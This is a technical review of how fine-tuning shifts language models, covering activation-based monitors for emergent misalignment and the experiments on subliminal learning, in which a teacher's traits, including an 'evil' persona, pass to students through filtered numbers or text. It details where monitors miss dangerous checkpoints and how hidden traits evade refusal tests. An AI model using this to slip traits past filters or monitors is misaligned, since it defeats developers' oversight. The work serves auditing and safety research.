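Different kinds of fine-tuning tend to move a model in a similar direction. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation among the final shifts from the 48 calibration runs. Movement along it meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on correct maths solutions moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far. The axis therefore seems to partly reflect what fine-tuning does to an assistant in general.

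A projection also discards everything perpendicular to the axis. Suppose an axis gives a weight of 0.8 to lost harmlessness and 0.6 to lost helpfulness. A run that loses 5 units of harmlessness and no helpfulness scores 0.8 × 5 = 4, and so does a run that loses 2 units of harmlessness and 4 of helpfulness (0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4). Yet the first model might answer dangerous requests while the second has mostly become curt.

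Nghiem and colleagues found two Llama runs that had moved equally far along the main axis, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. The two runs had different profiles across the seven traits. In the sports experiment, monitors that used the whole profile gave false alarms on 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

Longer training makes false alarms more common. The researchers trained all four models on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, for 626 steps, about five times as long as in the main experiment. The models stayed safe throughout, but an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps and the distance moved per step cut false alarms to at most 2.8% in any model, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial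 advice. The full seven-trait profile was less reliable, and one version that also used the step count flagged 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints.

A student trained on ten thousand stories may have moved towards flattery simply because it trained for many steps. To check this, the developer should train a second student from the same reference model on the control teacher's stories, for the same number of steps. If the student moves 0.9 standard deviations along the flattery vector and the control student moves 0.7, most of the movement did not come from the teacher's flattery.

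### When the monitor needs recalibration

Changes in the setup tend to affect the monitor's threshold more than its ranking of checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues had another model paraphrase the prompts behind the trait vectors, the AUROC hardly changed (0.984), but the share of missed checkpoints rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Monitors fitted on LoRA runs kept an AUROC of about 0.93 on full fine-tuning but missed 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Full fine-tuning completed nearly all its movement along the main axis within ten steps, while LoRA took about sixty, so the same distance no longer corresponded to the same amount of misalignment.

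Transfer to larger models was unpredictable. A random forest fitted on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 but none in the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. Refitting it on the Qwen model's own runs reduced the share it missed to 16.4%.

The training runs used for calibration matter at least as much. The two test datasets that made models dangerous both consisted of bad professional advice, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When the researchers left medical advice out of the calibration data and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in the Llama model and all of them in the Qwen and Gemma models. This was partly because the calibration data had too few dangerous examples. A monitor fitted without any of the advice datasets missed 7.6% of the dangerous advice checkpoints if its calibration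 data included dangerous sports answers, and 68% if it didn't.

The low error rates therefore apply only to kinds of harm that resemble those in the calibration runs. To predict flattery after training on stories, the developer would need earlier runs in which training on stories made students flatter people, and others in which it didn't. Without such runs, the shift along the flattery vector is still a valid measurement, but the developer can't use it to predict the rate of flattering answers.

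### Reading the change without a list of traits

All these measurements depend on someone having chosen the right traits. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead start from the activation shift and try to find out what it represents. They run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and average the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Because the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the average reflects changes that are present in the student even on unrelated text.

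One way to interpret the difference is to insert it into the model's activations at the end of a prompt that just repeats words, and see which tokens the model predicts. Another is to steer the fine-tuned model with a multiple of the difference while it answers ordinary requests.

One of the 33 fine-tuned models was a subliminal learning student trained on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering produced a joke about a barista that mentioned a cosy coffee for cat lovers. The seven trait vectors above would not have revealed this preference.

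To test the method more objectively, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. After asking each model five questions, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent had more trouble with details, and its answers received a grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

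The method is better at finding subject matter than character. The activation results alone were enough to detect bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment. The subliminal result also comes from a single model with a concrete preference, and "cat" is much easier to recognise in a list of tokens than flattery.

Strong traces seem to be specific to narrow training data. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and weaker traces of training on a broader specialist domain. They suspect that the strong traces come from a form of overfitting, since a model trained only on documents about cakes can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's, the fine-tuned model became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents.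 Two of the three models they tested also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if they had overfitted.

Mixing in other data weakens the traces quickly. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 training documents containing false facts made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. In the smallest Llama model, belief in the false facts also fell as the traces faded, but the other two models kept more of that belief. A student can therefore learn the content of its training data and still show hardly any trace of it on unrelated text.

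Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data by comparing the models' outputs instead of their activations. At each position in a web text, they list the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, then find which tokens appear most often across the lists. This found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio they tested, up to two web documents for each fine-tuning document, and the agent did better with them too. They explain that the activation method needs a strong signal, whereas theirs can detect small increases in the scores of tokens that the model would still rarely choose. Their method requires both models to use the same tokenizer, which a student and its reference model normally do.

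The token lists can reflect format as well as content. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents. If a student were trained on ten thousand stories about AI characters, its list would probably include words about robots and storytelling for the same reason, whether or not its teacher was sycophantic. To correct for this, the developer can subtract the control student's activation shift or remove tokens that also appear in the control student's list. The remaining tokens may suggest a trait that nobody had thought to measure. The developer can then extract a persona vector for that trait and test the student's behaviour.

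## Comparing a teacher and a student that began with the same weights

The student's shift from the reference model shows how far training moved it, but not whether it moved towards the teacher. The developer can check the direction most directly when the teacher is the reference model with a system prompt to flatter, because the teacher and student then share the same coordinates.

Theory gives some reason to expect the changes in the teacher and the student to match. As Tang and colleagues recount, Cloud and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. How closely the activations of a real language model follow this pattern has to be measured.

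### The teacher's direction and the student's shift

Blank and colleagues define the teacher's direction t as

t = mean over x of [h_R(trait prompt, x) − h_R(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x runs over the user prompts from the training data, and h_R is the reference model's activation. The student's shift Δ is the activation shift defined in the previous section, with both models given the neutral prompt.

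Blank and colleagues compute both t and Δ at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model has written anything. The student never sees the trait prompt, so any shift must come from its new weights. They measure alignment as the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

Besides the trait, the teacher's direction includes whatever else the trait instruction changes, so it is not quite a persona vector. The developer should therefore also project the student's shift onto the flattery vector. If the teacher acquired its trait by fine-tuning, the natural equivalent of t is the teacher's mean activation minus the reference model's, both measured under the neutral prompt.

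Blank and colleagues fine-tuned students of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it on 10,000 number sequences for each trait. The traits included a love of cats, a love of haiku and a pirate persona. When prompted to describe itself, the Qwen student of the pirate teacher generated a description of a rum-swilling, treasure-hunting captain, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers. The cosine between each student's shift and its teacher's direction, averaged over all layers, rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. It stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from the same model under a neutral prompt.

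### Why the control matters

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a cosine of 0.1 is about six times the typical size for two random directions. Compared with random directions, the control student would appear to have learned a trait that its teacher didn't have. Training on number sequences evidently moves a model slightly along the persona vectors whatever the teacher's trait, so the relevant comparison is between the trait student and the control student.

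The shared part can be much larger. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports the same kind of measurement for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads text and images, with teachers that expressed a love of one of three animals or one of three colours. The 30 students had an average cosine of 0.63 with their own teachers' directions. But the six teachers' directions had cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 with one another, so a student of the owl teacher could easily have almost as high a cosine with the cat teacher's direction.

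To isolate what was specific to each trait, the experimenters subtracted the average for the category (animals or colours) from both the teachers' directions and the students' shifts. The average cosine was then 0.31 with a student's own teacher and -0.15 with the other two. The negative figure adds little, because three directions centred on their own average sum to zero, so a positive cosine with one requires a negative cosine with at least one of the others. All 30 students were closest to their own teacher, which is stronger evidence because only about ten would have matched by chance. Blank and colleagues also centred their vectors and found high similarity for matching traits and typically almost none for mismatched ones.

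To test for flattery, the developer could give several teachers prompts that differ only in the trait, such as flattery, bluntness or humour, and train a student on each teacher's stories. If the flattery student is no closer to the flattery teacher than to the others, its shift gives little evidence about flattery.

Behavioural measurements need a control too. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on data from a model with no preference can change how likely a student is to name a given trait. These changes were strongly related to how likely the student was to name that trait before training.

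### Direction and amount

A high cosine can go with a small movement. Suppose the teacher's direction is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and the student's shift is (1.2, 1.6, 1.5), which has length 2.5. The cosine is 10 / (5 × 2.5) = 0.8. But the student's projection on the teacher's direction is only 2, so it has covered 40% of the teacher's displacement. The share covered is

t · Δ / ‖t‖² = cosine × ‖Δ‖ / ‖t‖

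A control student helps to interpret both the cosine and the share:

| Shift | Coordinates | Cosine with (3, 4, 0) | Share of the teacher's displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | (1.2, 1.6, 1.5) | 0.80 | 40% |
| Control student | (0.3, 0.4, 1.2) | 0.38 | 10% |
| Student minus control student | (0.9, 1.2, 0.3) | 0.98 | 30% |

Most of the student's sideways movement also appears in the control student, so it probably comes from training on stories in general. Subtracting the control student's movement raises the cosine to 0.98. It also lowers the share to 30%, because a quarter of the student's movement towards the teacher was unrelated to the teacher's trait. The cosine alone does not show this drop.

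The students in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also matched their teachers more closely in direction than in distance. The average cosine between the students' and teachers' shifts was 0.63, but the students moved only 26% as far along the teachers' directions as the teachers did. These averages imply that a student's total shift was roughly 0.4 times as long as its teacher's, with slightly more movement perpendicular to the teacher's direction than along it.

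The size of the shift also depends on how much data the student is trained on. The experimenters measured this shift as how far the activations for unrelated images had moved towards those for images of the trait. For the animal and colour students, it averaged 0.8% of the distance with 10,000 number sequences and 5.4% with 100,000. Across all categories, the students' average shifts were between 13% and 46% of their teachers'.

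Behaviour may barely change until the shift is large enough to alter which answer is most likely, so a student that covers 40% of the teacher's displacement won't necessarily flatter 40% as much as the teacher.

### Four causal tests

Even a large shift towards the teacher could be a side effect with no influence on behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student.

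Two of the tests use the student's shift. In one, the researchers added this shift to the activations of the untrained reference model and asked the model for its favourite animal. In the other, they replaced the trained student's component along the shift with the reference model's component. For example, if the component is 1 in the reference model and 3 in the student, they set the student's to 1. Setting it to zero would have given the student a value that neither model normally has.

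The other two tests concerned the teacher's direction, t, and required training new students. In one, the teacher kept its trait prompt, but the experimenters removed the component along t from its activations while it wrote the training data. In the other, they dropped the trait prompt and had the reference model write the data while they added t to its activations.

They ran all four tests with prompted teachers and again with a Qwen teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers expressing a love of cats. After nine passes through the data, the fine-tuned teacher's student named cats in 19.2% of its answers.

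| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add the student's shift to the reference model | Trait rate rose significantly | Reproduced 58% of the preference |
| Undo the shift in the student | Removed over half of the trait behaviour | Removed over 80% of the preference |
| Remove the teacher's direction while it writes the data | Removed nearly all of the effect | Prevented transfer |
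| Write the data by steering alone | New students showed the trait well above the reference rate | Reproduced 50% of the preference |

The teacher's direction is therefore close to necessary for transfer, and the student's shift accounts for much, but not all, of the resulting behaviour. In Qwen, adding the shift did not fully reproduce the trained student's preference for cats, and undoing it did not fully remove the preference.

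The tests also used different versions of the directions. For the prompted Qwen teacher, the experimenters used the teacher's direction from layer 23 when generating data by steering, and the one from layer 20 when removing the direction. They took the student's shift from layer 10 and applied it at every layer. They chose the steering strength separately for each test. The results support the claim that a suitable direction exists at each stage, but not the claim that one fixed vector from one layer works at every stage.

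Adding the cat teacher's direction to the reference model lowered its loss on the teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, which was 32% of the improvement from putting the actual trait prompt in the context. The single vector captures much of what transmits the trait, but it leaves out most of the prompt's effect on the numbers.

Number sequences differ greatly from short stories, but Blank and colleagues also tested a closer kind of text. A teacher with a preference for tigers paraphrased a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers removed paraphrases with detectable references to tigers, trained a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student on the rest, and again found that the directions were largely necessary and sufficient. They report the same for computer code. A developer therefore has reason to run these tests on stories, although nobody has shown that a trait as diffuse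 as flattery behaves like a preference for an animal.

### Which traits transfer

If students learn a steering vector, traits that steer the reference model well should also transfer well. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. How strongly an animal's direction steered the reference model correlated at 0.752 with how often the trained student named that animal. Steering never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. The peacock direction steered well, but the preference did not transfer after two passes through the data but did after ten. Steering strength also predicted transfer in Llama and OLMo models.

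Tang and colleagues also found a strong correlation between steering and transfer when they varied how they fine-tuned the teachers of Pythia-160M students. But they could no longer detect it once they accounted for how strongly each teacher expressed the preference. A teacher with a stronger preference may yield both a more effective vector and more informative data. A developer may therefore be able to predict transfer as well by asking the teacher about its preferences as by steering, and asking takes less computation.

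The student may acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with 30 different traits in each category, such as colours or cities, and measured how the probability of all 30 answers changed. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. In one student trained on data from a teacher that loved vermilion, the log-probability of "red" rose by 10.89 relative to a control student, compared with 0.16 for "vermilion". By analogy, a flattering teacher might make a student more agreeable or effusive instead, so the developer should also test related traits.

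The student may also learn the subject of the teacher's prompt without the prompt's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the original model named a cat in 8% of answers about an animal it loves. Students of cat-loving teachers did so in 42%, and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%. The pattern varied by trait. Students of crimson-hating teachers named crimson as their favourite colour in 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students of crimson-loving teachers.

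A neutral control teacher can't show whether a student's shift represents the habit of flattery or only the topic. To check, the developer could add a teacher whose prompt discusses flattery at length but discourages it. If that teacher's student shifts as far along the flattery teacher's direction as the flattery teacher's own student does, the shift may represent the topic and not the habit.

### Steering vector distillation

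Blank and colleagues regard subliminal learning as one instance of a broader process, which they call "steering vector distillation". If a model writes text while a vector is steering it, a student that learns from this text comes to imitate the steering. To test the general claim, they replaced the trait prompt with a chosen vector, generated 100,000 number sequences per vector, and trained students on the sequences. Some vectors corresponded to recognisable styles, such as happiness or Shakespearean English, and others were random.

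In every case, the cosine between the student's shift and the vector at the steered layer exceeded 0.5 within 1,000 training steps, even for random vectors. But the students' behaviour changed towards a recognisable style only when direct steering with the vector could also produce that style. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang steered the teacher poorly, and those styles barely transferred although the students learned the vectors. A high cosine is therefore evidence that the student has learned from the teacher, but not that it has learned the trait.

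This account explains how meaningless data can transmit a preference. Adding a "cat" vector makes a model talk about cats when it can, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks. A filter removes the talk of cats and leaves the numbers. When the student trains on those numbers, the easiest way to predict them includes adding something like the original vector. The student then talks about cats when someone asks about animals. The vector's side effects on numbers depend on the particular model, which would explain why transfer is much weaker between different models.

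Blank and colleagues compared gradients on the cat teacher's numbers with gradients on neutral numbers and found a small but consistent component along the teacher's direction. Because the component is consistent, it accumulates over training. Suppose each sample pushes the student 0.01 units towards the teacher, with random variation of 0.1 in either direction. After one sample, the variation is ten times the push. After 10,000 samples, the pushes add up to 100 units, while the random variation adds up to only about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. In real training, the push weakens as the student improves. Researchers also dispute how much the result depends on LoRA and the choice of optimiser.

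### Recovering the vector from the data

Steered teachers allow a stricter test than prompted ones because the experimenter knows exactly which vector was added to the teacher's activations. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) used steered teachers in four open models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Some vectors corresponded to favourite animals and others to short false or harmful statements. The students again trained only on numbers.

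The students' shifts aligned with the teachers' vectors, most strongly at the layers where the experimenters had steered the teachers. Steering at later layers moved this peak later too, and subtracting the vector instead of adding it generally shifted the students the opposite way. A general side effect of fine-tuning would not follow the layer and sign of the teacher's vector so closely. The alignment also appeared on everyday questions unrelated to the trait, so a developer can look for it with neutral prompts.

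Morgulis and Hewitt then asked how much of the vector they could recover from the data alone. They froze the original model, allowed it only a single added vector, and fitted that vector to predict the number sequences, without access to the teacher's vector. Two models gave these cosine similarities between the fitted and original vectors:

| Model | Type of vector | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
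| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 9 animals | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 8 statements | 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 animals | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 statements | 0.63 | 0.16 to 0.97 |

Fitting a vector to numbers from an unsteered teacher gave cosines near zero. Another model could often identify the original trait from text written by a model steered with the recovered vector. Recovery sometimes succeeded even for statements that the students remained unlikely to produce, so a behavioural test alone could miss something that the training data had transmitted.

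Vector recovery is seriously limited as an auditing method because it assumes that the teacher was steered with one fixed vector over a continuous range of layers. Preliminary attempts with prompted teachers failed, so a developer can't rely on it if the teacher had a system prompt that encouraged flattery.

### Do prompted teachers transmit a vector?

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared students of steered teachers with students of prompted teachers in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The students of steered teachers shifted along the steering vector, with a sharp peak at the steered layer. The students of prompted teachers acquired the animal preferences about as well or better, but showed only a slight similarity to the same vector near the last layers.

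Part of the conflict with Blank and colleagues comes from how the vector is defined. Hadley and Gultepe took the model's activation when it was asked to talk about cats and subtracted its average activation for 55 animals. Their vector represents cats as a topic of conversation, whereas Blank and colleagues measured how a cat-loving prompt changes a model that is about to write numbers. The student of a prompted teacher could match Blank and colleagues' vector without matching Hadley and Gultepe's.

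Hadley and Gultepe also fitted a single added vector at one layer to each dataset. On data from steered teachers, the fitted vectors transferred the preference more strongly than LoRA did, but on data from prompted teachers they produced no reliable transfer. This result doesn't depend on how the cat direction is defined, so the definition can't explain all of the findings.

The two sets of results are compatible if a prompt changes a model's activations in many ways and only some of those changes resemble a fixed vector. The 32% figure for the cat prompt is consistent with this. Blank and colleagues also took their student vectors from students that had already learned the trait, which is easier than finding a vector from the data, and often applied them at every layer. The models differed too, and some may depend more on a single direction than others.

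A high cosine relative to the controls is good evidence that the student moved towards the teacher. A low cosine is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the student of a prompted teacher may have learned the trait in a way that a single average direction doesn't capture.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Other researchers have looked for the signal in the training text. Zur and colleagues proposed that some pairs of tokens are entangled, meaning that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. A language model computes scores for many thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. In their example, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A teacher that prefers owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would come to prefer owls.

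According to Hadley and Gultepe, Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer doesn't need this kind of entanglement. They traced most of the signal to "divergence tokens", a small fraction of positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Excluding these tokens from training removed most of the transfer.

Zhao and Zhong compared several of these explanations on the same data, which covered 30 traits in each of 12 Qwen2.5 settings. They calculated how well different measurements predicted which traits a student would pick up from which teacher, after removing effects common to all teachers or all answers.

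| Measurement | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| Effect of steering the original model with the teacher's direction | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| Similarity of the two traits' effects on the teacher's output probabilities | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Three measures based on entangled tokens | -0.13 to 0.44 |

The teacher's direction was the best predictor of transfer in most settings, but the broad change in output probabilities was also informative. Only the measures that depend on a few entangled tokens gave weak results, so those results are not evidence against examining the text in general. These findings are all correlations, and Zhao and Zhong leave open which signals cause the transfer.

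Divergence tokens mark where the student can learn about the teacher, and the steering vector describes what it learns there. Suppose the teacher's vector slightly favours one number over another. If the two were equally likely, a small push might raise the favoured number's probability from 50% to 52.5%. If that number already had a probability of 99%, the same push would raise it only to about 99.1%. The vector therefore changes probabilities most where the teacher's options were almost equally likely, which is where divergence tokens should occur.

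Neither account explains why a love of cats should make particular numbers more likely. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the connection is mostly an accident of the model's weights. When they added random noise to the weights and used the same altered copy as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the connection depended on meaning, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. They tried only one version of this experiment, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't establish it.

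It is also unclear how much the order of the numbers matters, because results differ between models. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the biased teacher's sequences, then drew new sequences at random with those frequencies. These random sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with about a billion parameters. Earlier tests on larger chat models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the transfer.

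## How training choices and repeated generations change the result

Students trained on the same text may or may not show the teacher's trait, depending on how the developer trains and tests them. If the student of the flattering teacher shows no extra flattery, the stories may not have carried the trait. But the learning rate may also have been wrong for the LoRA rank, or the test may have used a different system prompt from training. Studies of subliminal learning include examples of the last two problems.

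### LoRA rank and learning rate

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and varied the rank of the LoRA update. Before training, the model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The students of a wolf-loving teacher gave these rates:

| LoRA rank | Answers naming a wolf |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
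| 16 | 22.0% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 64 | 46.3% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 256 | 22.0% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

Full fine-tuning transferred no animal preference, and Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. The best LoRA rank also depended on the animal. The preference for cats peaked at 39.0% at rank 8 and fell to 1.4% at rank 128, where the preference for eagles peaked at 71.9%. Someone who tested only rank 128 would have concluded that the preference for eagles transfers but the preference for cats doesn't.

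All these LoRA runs used a learning rate of 0.0002, and *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) attributes part of the pattern to that choice. Nief and colleagues set α equal to the rank r, so the factor α/r in the LoRA formula is 1. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, two at rank 2 and 64 at rank 64, so the same learning rate changes the weights less at the lower rank. With a fixed α, the best learning rate would have been roughly the same at every rank.

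Feng tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and discarded models that had become incoherent. With 10,000 sequences, students trained at low LoRA ranks acquired the preference for cats, but those trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning stayed at the baseline at every learning rate. With 250,000 sequences, students at every LoRA rank mentioned the teacher's favourite animal more often when asked for a short story. Fully fine-tuned students approached that level as the data grew towards a million sequences.

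The extra data helped because it was new. At high ranks, forty passes through 10,000 sequences (400,000 examples) produced a smaller increase in the preference than two passes through 25,800 sequences (51,600 examples). Feng suggests that new sequences add new divergence tokens, which repeating old sequences doesn't do. This doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data.

The way a dataset is generated also affects its variety. The sequences that Blank and colleagues released all came from requests with the same random seed. According to Feng, the first numbers in those answers have an entropy of 6.7 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 100 values, while freshly generated data has 9.6 bits, equivalent to almost 800.

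Feng also trained a small OLMo model with DPO on ordinary preference pairs, and in that experiment transfer rose with rank, at least in open-ended answers. The pairs were selected because an owl-loving system prompt made the teacher favour the chosen response more strongly. The trait and student model differed from those in the number experiment, so the training method may not be the only reason the results differ.

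Feng's results use the learning rate that worked best, so they show that transfer is possible at every rank, but not that it is likely at default settings. A developer who wants to rule out transfer needs a similar search over learning rates. Testing the exact settings of a planned training run is a better way to estimate the risk of that run.

### Full fine-tuning and the optimiser

Morgulis and Hewitt found in four models with steered teachers that full fine-tuning can transfer a trait from only 10,000 sequences if the teacher's signal is strong enough. They fitted each steering vector to produce the target answer, then used the greatest strength at which the teacher still completed the number task properly. An ordinary system prompt isn't optimised this way. With prompted teachers, even LoRA produced meaningful transfer in only one of the four models.

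They also found transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all weights. Blank and colleagues did not.

| Study | Teacher | Number sequences | Full fine-tuning | LoRA with plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 | No transfer | Transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted | 10,000 | No transfer | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | 10,000 | Transfer | Transfer |
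| Feng | Prompted | Up to 1 million | Transfer with enough data | Not tested |

The full fine-tuning results are compatible with this, since transfer appeared with either a stronger signal or much more data. Blank and colleagues' experiments with steered teachers also fit, because their students still learned the steering vectors and changed their style under full fine-tuning, though less than under LoRA.

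Blank and colleagues attribute SGD's failure to uneven gradient sizes. A small fraction of the LoRA weights have much larger gradients than the rest and dominate the SGD updates, so the slight push towards the teacher's direction has little effect. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 100 that is unrelated to the trait, while a thousand others have gradients of 0.1 that favour the trait. SGD moves the first weight a thousand times as far as each of the others, so a learning rate low enough to keep the first weight stable barely moves the rest. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so all the weights move by similar amounts.

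To test this, they ran SGD with a separate scale for each weight, taken from an earlier Adam run. The trait still transferred when they froze the 10% of weights with the smallest scales, which have outsized gradients, and gave the rest a single shared scale. The frozen weights therefore seem to mask the signal when they are trained, and the transfer doesn't seem to need them. Plain SGD failed to transfer the trait even when its final training loss matched Adam's, so a poor fit to the numbers can't explain the failure.

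Adaptive scaling may help without being required. Morgulis and Hewitt got SGD to work after a search that ended at learning rates of 0.3 to 1, compared with 0.0002 to 0.0009 for Adam. Findings for prompted teachers still conflict. Nief and colleagues report similar transfer with SGD and Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

### The system prompt in training and testing

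Qwen has a default system prompt that introduces the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained students with this prompt, with a version that introduces the model as ChatGPT, or with an empty prompt. They then tested every student with all three. At rank 32, the students of the wolf-loving teacher named a wolf this often:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
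|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Both large effects occur when the training and test prompts match. A developer who trained with the ChatGPT prompt and tested with the Qwen prompt would have missed a preference that appeared in nearly every answer under the training prompt.

The ChatGPT prompt probably makes the model name wolves more often whatever its training, which would explain why the 19.9% is above the 8.9% baseline even without transfer. Students trained with the empty prompt scored almost the same under the ChatGPT prompt, and the two groups stayed within two points of each other at every rank. Each test prompt therefore needs its own baseline.

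Using the same prompt in training and testing doesn't guarantee transfer. Students of a teacher that preferred owls named owls in up to 21.4% of answers when both stages used the Qwen prompt. When both used the ChatGPT prompt, the rate never exceeded 1.5%, against a baseline of 1.3%.

Nief and colleagues traced the effect to particular tokens by switching the LoRA update on and off at individual tokens while the student answered. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the update was active only at the "Qwen" tokens in the system prompt, and the preference disappeared when the update was active at every token except these. In students trained with an empty system prompt, the chat-format markers played the same role. The trait seems to depend on tokens that appeared in every training example.

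The developer should therefore run the student, the control student and the reference model with the exact training prompt, an empty prompt, a prompt for a different assistant and the prompt planned for deployment, and measure both behaviour and activation shifts under each. With Qwen, the empty prompt must be set as an empty string, because leaving it out restores the default system prompt.

### The amount of data

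With too little data, the student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, using 16 animals and 16 plants as the teachers' favourites. For each trait, they also had a matched control teacher continue the same kind of number sequences under the same filters, and trained a control student on its output. They then subtracted the control student's score from the student's, for the teacher's favourite and for every alternative on a fixed list.

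When students were trained on 1,000 sequences, their preference for the teacher's favourite animal increased more than for any alternative in only 2 of 16 cases. With 40,000 sequences, this happened in 14 cases. For plants, the count increased from 2 with 10,000 sequences to 11 with 100,000. Students trained on less data often moved towards a related or more popular answer. Data from a teacher that preferred tigers could make a student prefer lions, and for several plants, students shifted towards ferns or roses instead. A small pilot that tests only for the teacher's exact trait could easily produce a negative result.

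More data usually means more training steps, so Dong and colleagues also held the number of steps fixed. Each student trained on about 300,000 examples, made up of 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times, 20,000 repeated 15 times or 60,000 repeated 5 times. As the number of distinct sequences increased, the trait score rose from 2.0 to 6.7 to 7.4, while the students became only slightly better at predicting the numbers. This agrees with Feng's finding about repetition.

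The amount of data mattered for harmful traits too. When the teacher had an evil system prompt, students trained only on its numbers gave more unsafe answers to 300 open questions:

| Student | Unsafe answers, judged by models | Unsafe answers, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 sequences | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 sequences | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 sequences | 33.7% | 38.0% |

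The students' probability of starting with a refusal stayed almost the same on a standard set of harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the change in the students.

Detecting all the traits of a teacher that has several may take even more data. When the system prompt named both a favourite animal and a favourite plant, the second was weaker in students trained on small and medium datasets and became more visible as the datasets grew. If the flattering teacher is also very formal, a pilot might detect only the formality.

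These counts do not apply directly to stories, which are much longer than number sequences and can express a trait in many more ways. Ordinary text may need fewer examples. Dong and colleagues found transfer with 1,000 general instruction answers, and it grew by about a third with 4,000. They also found transfer with 1,000 solutions to maths problems, but it grew little with up to 4,000. Full fine-tuning on filtered everyday answers also transferred traits, and the effect grew with more data. However, a filter that removes a trait's name can leave other visible hints of the trait in ordinary prose.

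Filtering can also leave much less data than the developer expects. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an owl preference into eight teachers, using the same recipe but different random seeds. All eight named owls in every test answer, yet the share of their number completions that passed a digits-only filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. For one teacher, only 444 of 30,000 completions were usable.

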